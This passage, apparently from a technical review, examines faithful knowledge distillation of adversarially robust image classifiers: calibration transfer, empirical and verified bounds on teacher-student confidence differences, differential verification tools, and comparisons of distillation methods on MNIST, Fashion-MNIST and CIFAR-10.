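At 4/255, the two students are almost equally robust, but the RSLAD student's rate of agreement with the teacher is nine percentage points higher. At 8/255, the ARD student is more robust but slightly less faithful on both measures. All the CIFAR-10 percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of 100 images, so a gap of one point may be a single image. The difference in confidences is firmer evidence because it has the same direction at all five radii tested.

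### Is a faithful student of a calibrated teacher calibrated?

A network is well calibrated in the ordinary sense if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives many images a top confidence of 0.8, it should classify about 80% of them correctly. Lamb and colleagues state, as a corollary of their framework, that a faithful student of a robust and well-calibrated teacher will also be well calibrated. They do not prove this, and whether it is true depends on how one measures calibration.

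The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and the actual frequency among inputs that receive that confidence. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that refutes the claim for this measure. Two inputs, a and b, are equally common, and only b belongs to the class in question. A teacher that gives both a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs with that confidence belong to the class. A student that gives 0.499 to a and 0.501 to b differs from the teacher by only 0.001 on each input. But each confidence now applies to a single input, whose true frequency is 0 or 1, so the student's ECE is 0.499, compared with 0 for the teacher.

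For a finite set of inputs, *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that such jumps occur only when a predictor gives several inputs exactly the same probability, which a real network rarely does. Without a jump, ECE is stable under sufficiently small changes, but a δ of 0.05 may be too large, because the confidences of thousands of test images lie so close together that it can reorder many of them. Researchers usually group confidences into bins before computing ECE, but the result can then depend on the number of bins. In the two-input example, the binned error is either zero or about 0.5, depending on whether that number is odd or even.

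Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, argue that a good measure should barely move when a forecast changes from 60% to 59.999%. Błasiok and colleagues propose one that meets this requirement, the distance from calibration. It is the average amount by which a predictor's confidences differ from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the two-input example, the student's distance is 0.001. For this measure, the claim holds with an allowance of δ:

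distance(student) ≤ distance(teacher) + average |teacher − student| ≤ distance(teacher) + δ

The first inequality, which appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is the triangle inequality. If the teacher is within 0.02 of some calibrated predictor and the student is within δ = 0.05 of the teacher, then the student is within 0.07 of that predictor.

These results are for yes-or-no labels. They extend to ten classes if each class is treated as a separate question, such as whether an image shows a 3. However, people usually judge a classifier by its confidence in the class it predicts, and the guarantee can fail for this measure when the student and teacher predict different classes. Suppose there are two classes, 51% of images belong to the first, and the teacher always gives the first class 0.51 and the second 0.49. The teacher is perfectly calibrated, since it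 is 51% confident and right 51% of the time. A student with a δ of 0.02 could swap the two confidences on images of the first class and copy the teacher on the rest. It would still be 51% confident in each prediction, but every prediction would be wrong.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a student, but faithfulness does not exclude it. The damage to calibration is limited by how often the class flips, meaning that the student predicts a different class from the teacher. A flip can happen only where the teacher's lead is 2δ or less. According to a lemma in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), changing the labels of a share φ of inputs changes the distance from calibration by at most 5φ. The label here is whether the prediction is correct, which can change only where the class flips. If the class flips on a share φ of images, the student's distance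 is therefore at most the teacher's plus δ + 5φ. With a δ of 0.05 and flips on 1% of images, the student's distance exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.10.

This argument does not depend on the teacher's robustness. For ordinary test images, it is enough for the confidences to be close on them. For attacked images, the teacher would have to be well calibrated under attack, which good calibration on clean data does not guarantee.

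Experiments on clean images support a weaker form of the claim. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled groups of networks into single students. The student that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that standard distillation passes on accuracy but may not pass on calibration. The two findings are compatible because standard distillation often leaves a large difference between the teacher's and the student's confidences.

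### Searching for the largest difference

Lamb and colleagues estimate δ* from below with PGD. Each step changes the pixels to increase the largest difference between the two networks' confidences, rather than one network's loss, so the gradient passes through both networks. The difference reached after a set number of steps is an empirical lower bound on δ*, because the networks differ by that much at an image in the ball. A high value proves that the student is unfaithful, but a low value may only mean that the search failed. Failure is a particular risk when both networks are almost certain of their answers, because the gradient then nearly vanishes.

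The bound also depends on the number of steps. For one Fashion-MNIST image at radius 8/255, Lamb and colleagues compared the RSLAD student with one from their own training method, faithful distillation:

| PGD steps | RSLAD student | Faithful distillation student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0468 | 0.0506 |
| 5 | 0.0683 | 0.0697 |
| 25 | 0.0718 | 0.0709 |
| 50 | 0.0718 | 0.0711 |

The RSLAD student looks more faithful than the other after 5 PGD steps but less faithful after 25. On a second image the ranking reverses twice, and on a third it reverses between 25 and 50 steps. Lamb and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare methods on empirical measures alone, and they also compute a verified upper bound, which the next section explains. The reversals are small, though. After 50 steps, the two students differ by at most 0.0013 on any image. PGD cannot reliably rank nearly equal students,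 but these examples do not show that it misses large differences.

Published values of distillation agreement may also overstate the true agreement. They come from a 50-step PGD attack that pushes the student away from the teacher's predicted class, and this attack may miss disagreements.

### How closely students match their teachers on ordinary images

At a radius of zero, distillation agreement is the share of test images on which the two networks predict the same class. Increasing the radius cannot raise the agreement or lower δ*, so a student that does not match its teacher on clean images cannot be faithful around them. Most research on how well students match their teachers, often under the name of fidelity, uses teachers that were not adversarially trained.

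Stanton and colleagues found that a student can match its teacher nearly perfectly on an easy task. They distilled a small MNIST network into another with the same architecture, using up to about 700,000 extra images of handwritten characters, and the two agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student distilled from an ensemble of five networks agreed with its teacher on about 86% of test images at best.

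The student's limited size cannot be the main cause of low agreement, because agreement was also low when teacher and student had the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues trace much of the problem to optimisation. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on only 79% of the student's training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. When they started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%, so a faithful student existed that training from a random start had not found. With 25% teacher weights or less, training settled on a worse solution.

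Agreement figures need a control, because two accurate networks agree on most images regardless of distillation. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) reports agreement of 95.3% to 95.5% for ResNet students on CIFAR-10. If a teacher is right on 95.4% of images and a student is right on 94.9%, they must agree on at least 90.3%.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used such a control, a second network trained from the teacher's initial weights without distillation and with the data in a different order. On TinyImageNet, the control disagreed with a ResNet50 teacher on 15.3% of test images and a distilled student disagreed on 15.1%, so distillation added almost no agreement. That teacher had fitted its training images almost perfectly. With a teacher that trained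 on heavily altered images and still made errors on them, the control disagreed on 19.6% and the student on 13.6%. The student's extra agreement was mostly on images the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 points. Seguin and colleagues found a similar pattern for robustness. Overfitted teachers passed it on poorly, and the transfer depended largely on the images the teacher got wrong.

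The remaining differences in confidence are partly systematic. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared student and teacher confidences image by image in more than 20 settings. In all their image experiments, when the teacher had low confidence in its predicted class, the student often had even less. This happened even when the two networks had the same architecture. They argue that the exaggeration is a side effect of a regularisation that can make the student more accurate than its teacher, so requiring the student to be faithful may reduce its accuracy.

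Stanton and colleagues found that adding synthetic images to the training set improved the student's agreement with its teacher on the test set but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the enlarged training set. Adversarial distillation generates new attacked images at every step, so it may face the same trade-off, especially when the student is small.

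## How is the largest teacher-student difference bounded with certainty?

An attack gives only an empirical lower bound on δ*, the largest difference between the two networks' confidences in a ball. Guaranteeing that a student is faithful takes a verified upper bound, a number that the difference provably never exceeds. Lamb and colleagues start from the exact problem:

δ* = max over x in the ball of maxᵢ |softmax(g_t(x))ᵢ − softmax(g_s(x))ᵢ|

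Here g_t(x) and g_s(x) are the teacher's and the student's logits for the image x, and i runs over the classes. The constraints are the equations of every layer in both networks. Solving this problem fully would give δ*, but that is difficult because every ReLU has a kink at zero and the softmax is curved. The difference can therefore have many local maxima within the ball, and PGD may reach one that is not the largest.

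Lamb and colleagues replace the kinks and curves with simpler bounds that contain them. The simplified problem allows every combination of values that the real networks can produce, and some that they cannot, so its maximum is at least δ*.

### From pixels to confidences

The method treats the two networks separately until the last step:

1. For each ReLU, find a range that contains every input it can receive when x is in the ball.
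2. Replace the ReLU with straight lines above and below it.
3. Bound the logits, and then the differences between them.
4. Convert these into a lowest and a highest confidence for each class.
5. Compare each network's highest confidence with the other's lowest, and take the largest gap.

A ReLU needs no replacement if its input range lies entirely on one side of zero, because it is a single straight line over that range. Otherwise, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For an input z in [−0.1, 0.3], those values are 0 and 0.3, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 0.1). The output is also at least 0 and at least z, and these two lower lines form a triangle with the upper one. The approximation is worst at z = 0, where the triangle allows an output of up to 0.075 although the ReLU gives 0.

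Every remaining constraint up to the logits is linear, so a solver can find the lowest and highest value of each logit in the simplified network. Lamb and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi. They call the problem both a linear program and a mixed-integer program, but linear constraints alone don't require integer variables.

CROWN computes its bounds without a solver. It keeps only one lower line per ReLU and substitutes the lines backwards through the layers until each logit lies between two linear functions of the pixels. The extremes of a linear function over the ball are easy to find, because each pixel moves to one end of its range. This is faster, but discarding a lower line makes the bounds looser. Lamb and colleagues report that Gurobi gives tighter bounds in a reasonable time if both networks are small enough. Their MNIST teacher has five hidden layers of 30 neurons, and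 its students have four layers of 20.

A convolution is a linear operation, so the method handles it like a fully connected layer. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of several neighbouring values, and the method bounds this output by the largest of their lower bounds and the largest of their upper bounds. If two values lie in [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.6], their maximum lies in [0.2, 0.6]. These bounds are valid, but keeping only these two numbers loses the information about how the pooled value depends on the pixels. Lamb and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks have a pooling layer directly after the first convolution and its ReLU, which may partly explain why their CIFAR-10 bounds are loose.

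To bound the softmax, they divide its numerator and denominator by exp(zᵢ):

confidenceᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zᵢ)), summed over the other classes j

The confidence depends only on differences between logits, and it falls when any zⱼ − zᵢ rises. Inserting the upper bounds on these differences therefore gives a lower bound on the confidence, and inserting the lower bounds gives an upper bound. The final result is the largest value, over all classes, of:

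max(teacher's highest − student's lowest, student's highest − teacher's lowest)

### An example with two classes

Suppose the solver has found the following ranges for the logits:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | [2, 3] | [1, 3] |
| Second logit | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Second logit minus first | [−3, −1] | [−3, 0] |
| Confidence in the first class | [0.731, 0.953] | [0.5, 0.953] |

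The teacher's highest confidence in the first class exceeds the student's lowest by 0.453, and the student's highest exceeds the teacher's lowest by 0.222. The verified upper bound on their difference is therefore 0.453. The second class gives the same bound because each model's two confidences add up to one.

Some of this may be slack, because the calculation lets the two logits of a network vary independently. If the teacher's logits were 2 + x and x, with x between 0 and 1, they would have the ranges in the table, but the second would always be 2 below the first, so the teacher's confidence would always be 0.881. A solver can avoid this slack by minimising and maximising the difference zⱼ − zᵢ directly. For ten classes, that takes 90 linear programs per network, compared with 20 for the individual logits. Lamb and colleagues' formula, as printed, uses the ranges of the individual logits.

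### Why an exact copy gets a bound above zero

Suppose the student is an exact copy of the teacher in the table. The true difference is zero at every image, but both networks have the range [0.731, 0.953], so the verified upper bound is 0.222. The calculation subtracts the student's lowest confidence from the teacher's highest, even if these occur on different images in the ball.

A more accurate verifier for single networks could not remove this slack. If the teacher's confidence actually varies from 0.731 to 0.953, no valid range for either network can be narrower, and the bound on the difference between the teacher and its copy is still 0.222.

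The size of the effect follows from a short proof. For one class, let the teacher's confidence lie in [a, b] and the student's in [c, d]. The bound for that class is the larger of b − c and d − a. These two gaps add up to the sum of the two widths:

(b − c) + (d − a) = (b − a) + (d − c)

The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the bound is at least half the sum of the widths. What remains is the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges:

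bound = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)] + |(a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2|

In the two-class example, the widths contribute 0.337 and the midpoints 0.116, for a total of 0.453. Only the midpoint term measures how far apart the two networks are. The width term measures how much each network's confidence can vary in the ball, plus any slack from the relaxation.

A student can therefore get a smaller bound by having a narrower range. For example, a student whose confidence in the first class is 0.842, the midpoint of the teacher's range, for every image in the ball has a bound of 0.111, half that of the exact copy. If the teacher reaches both ends of its range, this student differs from it by 0.111 on some images, while the copy never differs. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the two students in the wrong order.

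Adversarial training tends to make confidences vary less within the ball, so a robust student may get a low bound partly for that reason. The bound also always includes half the teacher's width, so no student of the teacher in this example can get a bound below 0.111. If the verifier's ranges for both networks grow to [0, 1], the bound is 1 and gives no information about the student. Lamb and colleagues' bounds come close to 1 on Fashion-MNIST at radius 20/255, where they average at least 0.985 for every training method.

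Comparing one student's upper bound with another's lower bound avoids the ranking problem. For one CIFAR-10 image at radius 4/255, Lamb and colleagues report that attacks found a teacher-student difference of 0.405 for an RSLAD student, while the difference for a faithful distillation student provably never exceeds 0.375. The faithful distillation student is therefore more faithful on that image at that radius. If the two students' ranges between lower and upper bounds overlap, their order remains unproven.

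### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Differential verification directly bounds the difference between two networks. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the approach for networks with the same structure and slightly different weights, such as a network and a copy with its weights rounded to fewer digits.

They illustrate the problem with f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The functions never differ by more than 0.1. Bounding each function's output separately gives [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], which would allow a difference of up to 4.1.

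ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other. It moves through both networks in step, and for each pair it tracks the range of each neuron and the range of their difference. At the pixels the difference is zero, because both networks receive the same image. At each later layer, the difference entering a neuron is a sum over its incoming connections:

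new difference = Σ (second network's weight × old difference + difference in weights × first network's value)

For 2.1x and 2x, the old difference is zero and the weights differ by 0.1, so the new difference is at most 0.1. Applying a ReLU to both values cannot increase the distance between them, so 0.1 remains a valid limit. A verifier that bounds the two ReLU outputs separately gets [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], which still allows a difference of 2.1.

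For an exact copy of the teacher, this lowers the bound from 0.222 to 0. The copy has the same weights, so the difference is zero at every layer, and equal logits give equal confidences.

If the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input in half and analyses both halves. It chooses an input whose range is wide and whose effect on the two networks differs most. Splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in the control systems that Paulsen and colleagues mainly designed the method for. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range only once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

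Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. Each problem compared a network with a copy whose weights were cut from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 within 30 minutes each. ReluVal and DeepPoly, two verifiers for single networks, proved 413 and 322 when given both networks merged into one.

Their MNIST tests show how the results depend on network size. Each test allowed every pixel to change by up to three of the 256 brightness levels and asked for a proof that the logit of the target class differs by less than 1. The table gives the number of images out of 100 for which each tool found a proof:

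| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| 2 × 512 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 1024 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

These networks are much larger than Lamb and colleagues' MNIST networks, but the perturbations are smaller. Three brightness levels correspond to a radius of about 0.012, while the MNIST radii run from 0.025 to 0.2.

A bound on logits also has to be converted into a bound on confidences before it can serve as a faithfulness bound. If no logit differs between the networks by more than η, the difference between any two logits changes by at most 2η from one network to the other. By the softmax formula, no confidence can then differ by more than tanh(η/2), which is slightly less than η/2. A limit of 0.1 on every logit therefore guarantees a δ of 0.05. The limit of 1 in the MNIST tests would guarantee only a δ of 0.46, and only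 if it held for all ten logits instead of just the target's.

### Tighter and faster differential bounds

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaces ReluDiff's fixed limits on the difference after a ReLU with sloping ones. The upper limit uses the same formula as the upper line for a single ReLU, but with Δ, the difference before the ReLU, in place of the neuron's input. If Δ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], the difference after the ReLU is at most 0.75(Δ + 0.1) and, by a similar argument, at least 0.25(Δ − 0.3). For two nearly identical networks, the range of Δ is narrow even when the neurons' own values vary widely, so these lines introduce little slack.

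NeuroDiff also gives the differences at some early neurons their own symbols, such as x₃, and carries these symbols through later layers. If one path through the network adds x₃ and another subtracts it, the two terms cancel, whereas the widths of numerical ranges would add up.

Paulsen and Wang show the gain from each step on a small network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2. The second network has the same weights rounded to whole numbers:

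| Method | Bounds on the difference in output |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Sloping limits | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Sloping limits and symbols | [−1.65, 1.18] |

On their full set of tests, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than an improved version of ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate. The next table gives the average bound on the logit difference for the 4 × 1024 MNIST network, after a single pass with no splitting. The last column converts NeuroDiff's bound into a limit on confidences, assuming it held for every logit:

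| Largest change per pixel | ReluDiff, improved | NeuroDiff | Implied limit on confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 levels | 1.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 8 levels | 3.80 | 1.30 | 0.57 |

Even when two networks differ only in how their weights are rounded, the guarantee becomes weak at a perturbation radius of eight brightness levels (0.03), well below the usual MNIST radii.

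In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) replaced the ranges with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. This preserves the link between neurons that depend on the same unknown, so their variation can cancel. VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference.

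In proving that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance, VeryDiff had a median speedup over earlier tools of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks (networks with some connections removed) that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speedup over the general verifier α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

VeryDiff gave no advantage in proving that two networks always predict the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general. A difference of 0.1 between the networks' outputs leaves the prediction unchanged when the top logit leads by 5, but may change it when the lead is 0.05. A verifier must therefore also bound that lead within a single network.

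One solution is to require the teacher and student to agree only where a network is confident. VeryDiff proved this weaker property on 327% more benchmark problems than α,β-CROWN did. The property could suit a device that refers uncertain cases to a person, but it does not limit how far the student's confidences can differ from the teacher's.

### Students whose neurons do not match the teacher's

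Differential verification needs two networks of equal depth. Lamb and colleagues' MNIST students have one fewer hidden layer than their teacher, and narrower layers. Both mismatches are easy to fix. Teuber and colleagues note that a verifier can pad a narrower layer with zeros. An engineer can also deepen the student by adding a layer that copies its inputs, because the outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so a second ReLU leaves them unchanged.

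A more serious problem is that nothing makes a student trained from a random start put each feature in the same position as its teacher. Suppose a teacher computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the student has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both networks output |x|, so their true difference is zero. But a differential verifier pairs ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), and NeuroDiff's general formulas then bound the difference by 2. Relaxing each ReLU to a triangle and bounding the two networks separately gives a tighter bound of 1.

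Reordering the student's neurons would bring the bound back to zero in this example. But two independently trained networks may not match well in any order, and then their weight differences are large and the method loses its advantage. A student made by pruning the teacher and then distilling into what remains would be a much better candidate, because it starts with the teacher's own neurons.

The published gains fit this explanation. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff were tested on networks with shortened weights, and VeryDiff's largest speedup was on pruned networks. Teuber and colleagues claim an advantage over general verifiers specifically for networks with similar weights.

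### Solving both networks as one problem

A general solver can check two networks for equivalence without matching their neurons, so the networks may have different structures. The solver receives the equations of both networks, with the same pixel variables as inputs to each. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes one such method, *MILPEquiv*, which writes both networks and the required property as one mixed-integer program.

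Sharing the pixels helps, but it does not remove all the slack if the ReLUs are still triangles. Take two copies of a single ReLU with the same input, in [−0.1, 0.3]:

| Method | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| Separate output ranges | 0.3 |
| Shared input, triangle for each ReLU | 0.075 |
| Shared input, exact ReLUs | 0 |

With triangles, the solver can set the input to 0 and choose an output of 0.075 for one copy and 0 for the other. Such gaps add up over many layers, which helps explain why existing verifiers failed when Paulsen and colleagues merged two identical networks into one and tried to prove that the outputs were equal. DeepPoly could not prove this and ReluVal timed out after several hours, while ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

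A mixed-integer program makes the bound exact by using yes-or-no variables. Lamb and colleagues' MNIST teacher and student would together need at most 230 of these variables. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two ReLU networks always predict the same class is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in theory as verifying a single network. Earlier work had shown that checking whether the two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other is also coNP-complete.

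Such a program could find the largest logit difference exactly. The softmax is not linear, so bounding the largest confidence difference would still require a relaxation or the conversion from logits given above.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) uses a different kind of solver, which decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The conditions are that both networks receive the same input and that their outputs violate the chosen standard of equivalence. If no solution exists, the networks are equivalent by that standard; any solution is a counterexample. The paper gives knowledge distillation as one of its motivations, and Teuber and colleagues also list student-teacher training among known uses of equivalence verification.

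### Work from 2026

Recent work has mainly extended these methods to comparisons other than teacher against student. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. When a bound is too loose, their tool SABRE chooses a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's value rises between the two inputs and one where it falls. On 817 problems, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this solved more problems than splitting on whether an individual neuron is active. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's approach to the same question. A similar splitting rule might help with a teacher and student, but only if their neurons can be paired.

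*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies a property closer to faithfulness. It looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. It joins the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then uses a verifier to prove that their logits for the true class differ by at most δ throughout a neighbourhood. The same construction would work for a teacher and a student if it covered every class.

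*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes "verified distillation", in which a simple symbolic program replaces part of a transformer. One of its methods compares the program with the part it replaces on every input in a finite set. This is infeasible for an image's perturbation ball, which contains too many images even if pixels take only whole brightness levels. At radius 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so the ball can contain up to 17³⁰⁷² images.

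When a full proof isn't feasible, a probabilistic guarantee may still be possible. *SimCert* (2026) proposes one for how similar a network is to its compressed version.

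## Does faithful distillation produce more faithful students than other methods?

Faithful distillation (FD), the training method that Lamb and colleagues propose, narrowly produced the student with the smallest proven difference from its teacher on MNIST. RSLAD did better than FD on the empirical measures for Fashion-MNIST. FD led on CIFAR-10, but part of its lead came from using a different training setting from the other methods.

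### The loss

FD attacks the difference between the two networks and then trains the student to reduce it. For a clean image x of true class y, the loss is:

(1 − α) · CE(student(x), y) + α · T² · KL(teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′))

The attacked image x′ is the image in the ball on which the teacher's and student's outputs diverge most. ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's output on the clean image as the target, whereas FD also runs the teacher on x′.

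1. Start near the clean image and run both networks on it.
2. Backpropagate the divergence through both networks to the pixels, take a PGD step that raises it, and project the result back into the ball.
3. Repeat for a set number of steps. The last image is x′.
4. Use the teacher's confidences on x′ as soft labels, and update the student while leaving the teacher fixed.

The attack in step 2 has two ways to raise the divergence. Write t and s for the teacher's and student's confidences at the current image. At temperature 1, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the student's logit for class i is sᵢ − tᵢ. With respect to the teacher's logit it is:

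tᵢ · [log(tᵢ/sᵢ) − KL(t ‖ s)]

If the teacher's confidences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the student's derivatives are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher's are 0.18, −0.10 and −0.08. The attack therefore changes the pixels to make the teacher more confident in class 1 and the student less confident. RSLAD's attack uses only the student's derivatives because its target stays fixed.

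The two attacks can pick different images. Suppose the teacher's confidences on the clean image are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ball contains two candidates for x′:

| Candidate | Teacher's confidences there | Student's confidences there | Divergence RSLAD measures | Divergence FD measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

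RSLAD would select A, where the student already agrees perfectly with its teacher, and train the student to give the teacher's clean-image answer there instead. This makes the student more robust but less faithful. FD would select B, where the student and teacher disagree.

### How close FD is to RSLAD

Lamb and colleagues note that FD approaches RSLAD as the teacher's output becomes constant within the perturbation ball. On the same attacked image at temperature 1, FD's gradient on the student's logits is s − t′ and RSLAD's is s − t, where s is the student's output on that image, t′ is the teacher's output on it, and t is the teacher's output on the clean image. The gradients therefore differ by t − t′, so if the attack changes each of the teacher's confidences by at most 0.02, each entry of the gradient also differs by at most 0.02.

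This covers only the loss on the attacked image. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021), which introduced RSLAD, fixes the temperature at 1, while FD keeps the true label in its clean-image term. Even with a constant teacher, the two losses are the same only if α = 1 and T = 1.

Real teachers' predictions can also be far from constant under attack. The CIFAR-10 teacher in the RSLAD paper, a WideResNet trained with TRADES, classified 84.92% of clean images correctly and 53.08% under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The attack therefore turned a correct prediction into a wrong one on about 32% of test images, where RSLAD and FD would give a student very different targets.

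### How close FD is to AdaAD

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived almost the same loss from a different goal in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (AdaAD). They wanted the student to match its teacher at every point in every ball. Training on all those points is impossible, so they minimise the largest divergence instead. Lamb and colleagues did not include AdaAD in their experiments.

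| Method | Loss on the attacked image (weight α) | Loss on the clean image (weight 1 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| FD | T² · KL(teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′)) | CE(student(x), y) |
| AdaAD | KL(teacher(x′) ‖ student(x′)) | KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)) |
| RSLAD | KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x′)) | KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)) |

(Huang and colleagues print the student first in the divergence. The table follows the order that Lee and Chung use.)

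FD and AdaAD use the same attack and the same main loss term. At α = 1 the clean-image terms vanish, so the two losses differ only by a factor of T². This factor doesn't affect the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In the student's update, multiplying the loss by T² is the same as multiplying the learning rate by T² and dividing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by T².

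Huang and colleagues ran AdaAD at α = 1, and Lamb and colleagues ran FD at α = 1 on CIFAR-10, so the two groups trained their CIFAR-10 students in nearly the same way. The main addition by Lamb and colleagues is a test of how far the student's confidences can be from the teacher's. Huang and colleagues tested only accuracy.

### The experiment

For each dataset, Lamb and colleagues trained four students from the same adversarially trained teacher, one each with standard distillation, ARD, RSLAD and FD. They measured distillation agreement and robust accuracy under attack, as well as the empirical lower bound and verified upper bound on the largest confidence difference. They tested radii from 0.025 to 0.2 on MNIST and from 4/255 to 20/255 on Fashion-MNIST.

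The networks are very small because verified bounds had to be computed for them. The MNIST teacher has five hidden layers of 30 neurons and the students have four of 20. The teacher has 27,580 weights and biases and each student has 17,170, or 62% as many. A student this close to its teacher's size should imitate it more easily than a much smaller one would, so the MNIST results are only weak evidence about heavy compression.

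### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The next table gives the average verified bound on MNIST at radius 0.1. The last column doubles this bound to give the lead that the teacher needs throughout the ball to guarantee that the student makes the same prediction.

| Training method | Average verified bound | Teacher's lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 0.731 | Impossible (1.462) |
| ARD | 0.262 | 0.524 |
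| RSLAD | 0.290 | 0.580 |
| FD | 0.248 | 0.496 |

Most of the improvement comes from attacking the student during distillation, whichever adversarial method is used. All three methods cut the bound by at least 60% compared with standard distillation. FD's bound is 0.014 (about 5%) lower than ARD's and 0.042 (14%) lower than RSLAD's.

ARD's second place is unexpected because its attack uses the true label and not the teacher, which makes it the least related to faithfulness of the three adversarial methods. If the design of the loss determined the ranking, RSLAD, which is much closer to FD, should come second. A gap of 0.014 may therefore reflect something else, such as the random start of training or how easy each student happens to be to verify. Training each student several times would show how much of the gap is noise.

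A student also gets a lower verified bound if its confidences vary little in the ball, whether or not they follow the teacher's. This should favour RSLAD, which trains the student towards one fixed answer for the whole ball. FD still has the lower bound, so narrow confidence ranges alone are less likely to explain its lead over RSLAD.

On Fashion-MNIST, RSLAD does best on the empirical measures. At radius 20/255, the verified bounds are too close to 1 to rank the methods, so only the attacks provide useful evidence, and FD does not do best on them.

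RSLAD can do well here without training for faithfulness if the teacher's confidences barely change within the perturbation ball. The teacher's output on the clean image is then almost the right target throughout the ball, and the student has a simpler function to learn. Another possible explanation is that, when α is below 1, RSLAD also trains the student to match the teacher on the clean image, while FD trains it to match the label. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

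### CIFAR-10 and the weight of the label

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FD's average verified bound on the difference between teacher and student confidence is 0.864, which is too loose to determine the student's class. If the teacher's confidence were 0.9, the student's could be as low as 0.036. Attacks on the ARD and RSLAD students found average differences of only about 0.3 at this radius, so much of the 0.864 may be slack, but we can't tell how much from the bound alone.

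The problem with the comparison between methods is that Lamb and colleagues trained the FD student with α = 1 and the other students with α = 0.5. The FD student therefore never saw a true label, while the label had half the weight in standard distillation and ARD.

A label term moves the student away from its teacher even if training succeeds perfectly. Take standard distillation at temperature 1, where both terms use the same image. The loss is a cross-entropy with a mixed target, and it is lowest when:

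student(x) = α · teacher(x) + (1 − α) · label

Here the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the teacher gives the true class 0.7 and α is 0.5, the ideal student gives it 0.85, so the two differ by 0.15 even without an attack. With α = 1, the ideal student copies the teacher exactly. In ARD the two terms use different images, so the formula is only a guide, but the label still pushes the student toward a higher probability for the true class.

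Standard distillation might have performed much better on CIFAR-10 with FD's setting, since Goldblum and colleagues found that giving the label equal weight removed nearly all the robustness their student had inherited.

RSLAD is the fairest opponent, since its clean-image term also comes from the teacher and has no label in it. Lamb and colleagues report an ablation in which FD uses α = 0.5 like the rest. At radius 4/255, the averages are:

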